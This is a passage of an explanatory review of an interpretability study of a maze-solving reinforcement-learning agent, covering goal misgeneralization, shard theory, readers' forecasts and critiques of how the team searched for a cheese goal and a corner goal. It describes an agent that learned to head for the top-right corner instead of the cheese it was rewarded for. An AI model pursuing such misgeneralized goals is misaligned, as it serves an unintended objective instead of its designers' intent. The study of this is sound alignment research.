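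His argument rules out "go to the corner" as a complete description of what the network learned. But someone who thinks the network has a single goal could describe that goal as "go to the cheese if it is near the top right, and otherwise go to the corner". Subtracting the cheese vector doesn't distinguish this from two separate goals, because a mouse with the single conditional goal would also go to the corner if it couldn't detect the cheese.

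Either description fits the original account of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' definition averages over many possible goals and doesn't require the learned goal to be simple, or to earn full reward in training if pursued alone. They were also surprised that agents trained on larger regions kept relying on location. Turner disagrees more with the informal story people tell about the experiment, in which an agent swaps one simple goal for another.

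A reader doubted that anyone holds the view Turner attacks. The reader argued that if reward strictly took priority over inductive bias, training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its training data, and said they had never seen anyone predict that. This is a fair reply to the general claim that inductive bias only breaks ties. Turner limited his conclusion to "extremely confident versions" of the idea that training selects for reward-maximizing goals, and perhaps few people hold those.

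### Is the network too weak to count?

Another reader, responding to the team's later statistical analysis, thought the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. The reader expected that, as an agent got better at finding cheese, saying "it is trying to get the cheese" would become simpler and more accurate than describing it as a collection of shards.

A team member replied that the network seems very capable at its task, and that people probably wouldn't have called it too weak before seeing the results. The team member also said that an agent made of shards can choose moves by their consequences, but lacks a distinct search procedure that optimizes the same objective in every situation. They thought such a search would be very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. The Sokoban network is a partial counterexample, because it plans with convolutional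 filters, although it also has a memory.

The two discussed a bet on DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method in which the agent also learns a model of its surroundings. The reader offered even odds that a medium or large version, trained on the same mazes, would get the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes. The team member would have been "somewhat surprised" by that, so their predictions didn't differ much. Nobody in the discussion reported running the experiment.

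The reader also expected small changes to training, such as adding a second cheese region at the bottom right, to eliminate the strange behaviour. The team member thought many small changes would not do this, noting that even the 15×15 agent sometimes misses the cheese. However, the team member thought that scattering the same number of cheese squares across the maze might produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

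Even if the reader is right, the 5×5 network is still informative about misgeneralization, because misgeneralization arises when training covers too few situations. But it would provide little evidence about agents with more varied training.

### What shard theory predicts

The team's preferred explanation is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Turner developed. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, describes it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. Turner summarizes the theory in three claims. A network computes intermediate features of its situation, such as whether cheese is nearby in the maze. Training produces influences on behaviour, called shards, that depend on these features. The shards that are active at a given time together determine what the agent does.

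Turner's everyday example is that people tend to care more about a friend they can see. They learned to care about the friend mostly when they were together, so seeing the friend resembles the situations where they learned it. The same reasoning suggests that the mouse should pursue cheese most strongly in situations like those where it was rewarded for seeking cheese.

Mini and colleagues add that each shard consists of smaller parts, or "subshards", which an experimenter can change separately. They also claim that people can learn to predict which goals an agent will form from the rewards it receives. The maze results support these ideas unevenly:

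- The mouse is much more likely to get cheese that is close to the top-right corner, as the theory suggests.
- Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line closeness to the cheese matters after controlling for walking distance. The team predicted that it would, but the effect is the least secure of the three in the final regression.
- The decision square's distance from the corner at first seemed to have the opposite effect to the one the team expected.

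The successful prediction about distance from the corner also does little to distinguish shard theory from other accounts, since almost any account of learning predicts that a network will behave most like it did in training when the situation is most like training. A result would favour shard theory only if an agent with fixed preferences couldn't easily produce it.

One such result would be a mouse whose priorities change as it moves. The team weakly suspects that this happens. Suppose that a mouse with fixed preferences gives the cheese a value of 8 and the corner a value of 12, and discounts each by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the decision square, the cheese is 10 steps away and the corner is 12:

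cheese: 8 × 0.9^10 ≈ 2.79

corner: 12 × 0.9^12 ≈ 3.39

The mouse heads for the corner. One step later, the cheese is 11 steps away and so is the corner:

cheese: 8 × 0.9^11 ≈ 2.51

corner: 12 × 0.9^11 ≈ 3.77

The corner's advantage has grown, so this mouse has no reason to turn back. The same holds for any fixed values and any constant discount factor below 1. If the vector fields often showed an arrow from the decision square toward the corner and an arrow on the next square pointing back, this kind of agent couldn't explain them. The team has the vector fields needed to check this, but hasn't reported a systematic search for such reversals.

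In 2024, Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct, but wished he had called it a "frame" instead of a theory. He also wished he had set out its claims as clear propositions, which would have been easier to criticize. The maze results illustrate the problem. When a reader asked where an agent trained with two cheese regions would go if it missed the cheese, a team member expected it to end up far to the right, either high or low, but couldn't say whether the agent would have one shard for going right, a separate shard for each corner, or something else.

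### Forecasts before the results

Shortly before the team published its main results, Turner (TurnTrout on the forum) invited readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive, which reduced the risk that readers would hear only about successes. The team members had recorded their own predictions during the project and promised to publish them later, but the post doesn't include them.

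Only a handful of readers answered, and not all of them answered every question:

| Forecast | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An edit can reduce how often the mouse gets the cheese by 90 per cent, while mostly preserving visits to the corner | 50–70% | Probably true |
| The team will conclude that the policy combines at least two sub-policies, roughly one for cheese and one for the corner | 60–85% | Roughly true |
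| In at least 75 per cent of mazes, changing at most 0.1 per cent of activations can easily send the mouse to a range of places | 10–62% | Not tested in this form |
| The network has a single objective that it plans towards | 0.5–80% | The team infers that it doesn't |
| The network has several goals that depend on context | 15–60% | The team infers that it does |
| The network has something stranger than either | 5–99% | Open |

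The first outcome is only "probably" true because the team measured the probability of the first step towards the cheese, not how often the network reached it. Subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of that step by about 96 per cent.

Mini and colleagues note that recent forecasters did not expect the network to have a single goal. The one reader who gave a single objective a probability of 80 per cent had been studying the Heist agent and may have answered after the results came out. The other three who gave numbers put the probability at 10 per cent or less, but they disagreed about the alternative, and two of them considered "something stranger" more likely than several goals.

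The questions about goals are also hard to score. Nobody specified in advance which measurements would count as evidence of several goals and which as evidence of something stranger. The question about two sub-policies is about what the team *will conclude*, so answering it partly means predicting what the researchers will decide. One reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a probability.

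The same reader anticipated the dispute over belief and motivation. TurnTrout had asked whether the network stores some influences on its decisions in an obviously interpretable form. The reader put the probability at about 99 per cent if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, but 15 per cent if the question was about the inputs to the final layers. Another question was whether one could edit what the agent is trying to do without affecting its ability to solve mazes. The reader gave this about 12 per cent, if it meant more than editing where the agent perceives the cheese. The team's best-known edit may change only where the agent perceives the cheese, so this reader might accept every measurement in the maze study without raising the 12 per cent.

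Another commenter pointed out that people can still explain away their mistakes after recording a prediction, and suggested writing down what to expect both if an assumption is true and if it is false. For example, the team had reasonable statistical grounds for dismissing the effect of the decision square's distance from the corner as an artefact, but nobody had said beforehand what the opposite sign would mean for shard theory.

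### Looking for two goals

Turner says of the maze study's search for several context-dependent goals, "We looked for those goals. We found those goals." Because they expected to find such goals, Mini and colleagues had dismissed mazes like seed 0, where the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, as exceptions.

The expectation also affected other parts of the study. In using the decision square, the team assumed that the cheese and the corner are the two destinations that matter. For its main post, it chose interesting vector fields to show the network competently pursuing both, and it acknowledges in a footnote that this gives a somewhat slanted view. Grietzer found channel 55 by looking through channels that the cheese affects. The team doesn't describe a similar search for channels that follow dead ends, junctions or the right-hand edge of the maze. The eleven channels are therefore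 good evidence that the network tracks cheese, but they don't show that cheese is more important to it than other features.

Other results could easily have gone against the team. An artificial mark in channel 55 might have left the mouse unable to navigate. Resampling the cheese channels from mazes with the cheese in a different place might have had no more effect than resampling other channels. The researchers also changed their minds, at least about how the network processes cheese, when experiments contradicted their first idea about the cheese vector.

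The evidence for a corner goal has faced fewer tests of this kind. One forecaster proposed a mechanism with no destination, in which some filters push the mouse up and to the right when it is near the bottom left, others do the same near the top right, and others detect obstacles and make moves into them less likely. Such a mouse would often end up in the top-right corner. Adding the top-right vector doesn't rule this out, since the vector could be strengthening the signals that favour up and right.

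Turner's results with larger coefficients imply that the unedited mouse in seed 0 tends to go down in the right-most column. This would be unexpected if the mouse had either a corner goal or a general push upwards.

A fairer test would measure where the mouse goes before proposing any destinations. The team could remove the cheese from several thousand mazes and use the policy's probabilities at every square to calculate where the mouse spends most of its time. It could then check how well competing explanations, such as a corner goal, a push up and to the right, or an attraction to the right-hand side, predict where the mouse stops in new mazes. If the mouse mostly stopped in the top-right region, even where the walls make it go left or down to get there, the result would support the corner goal using a test that could have counted against it.
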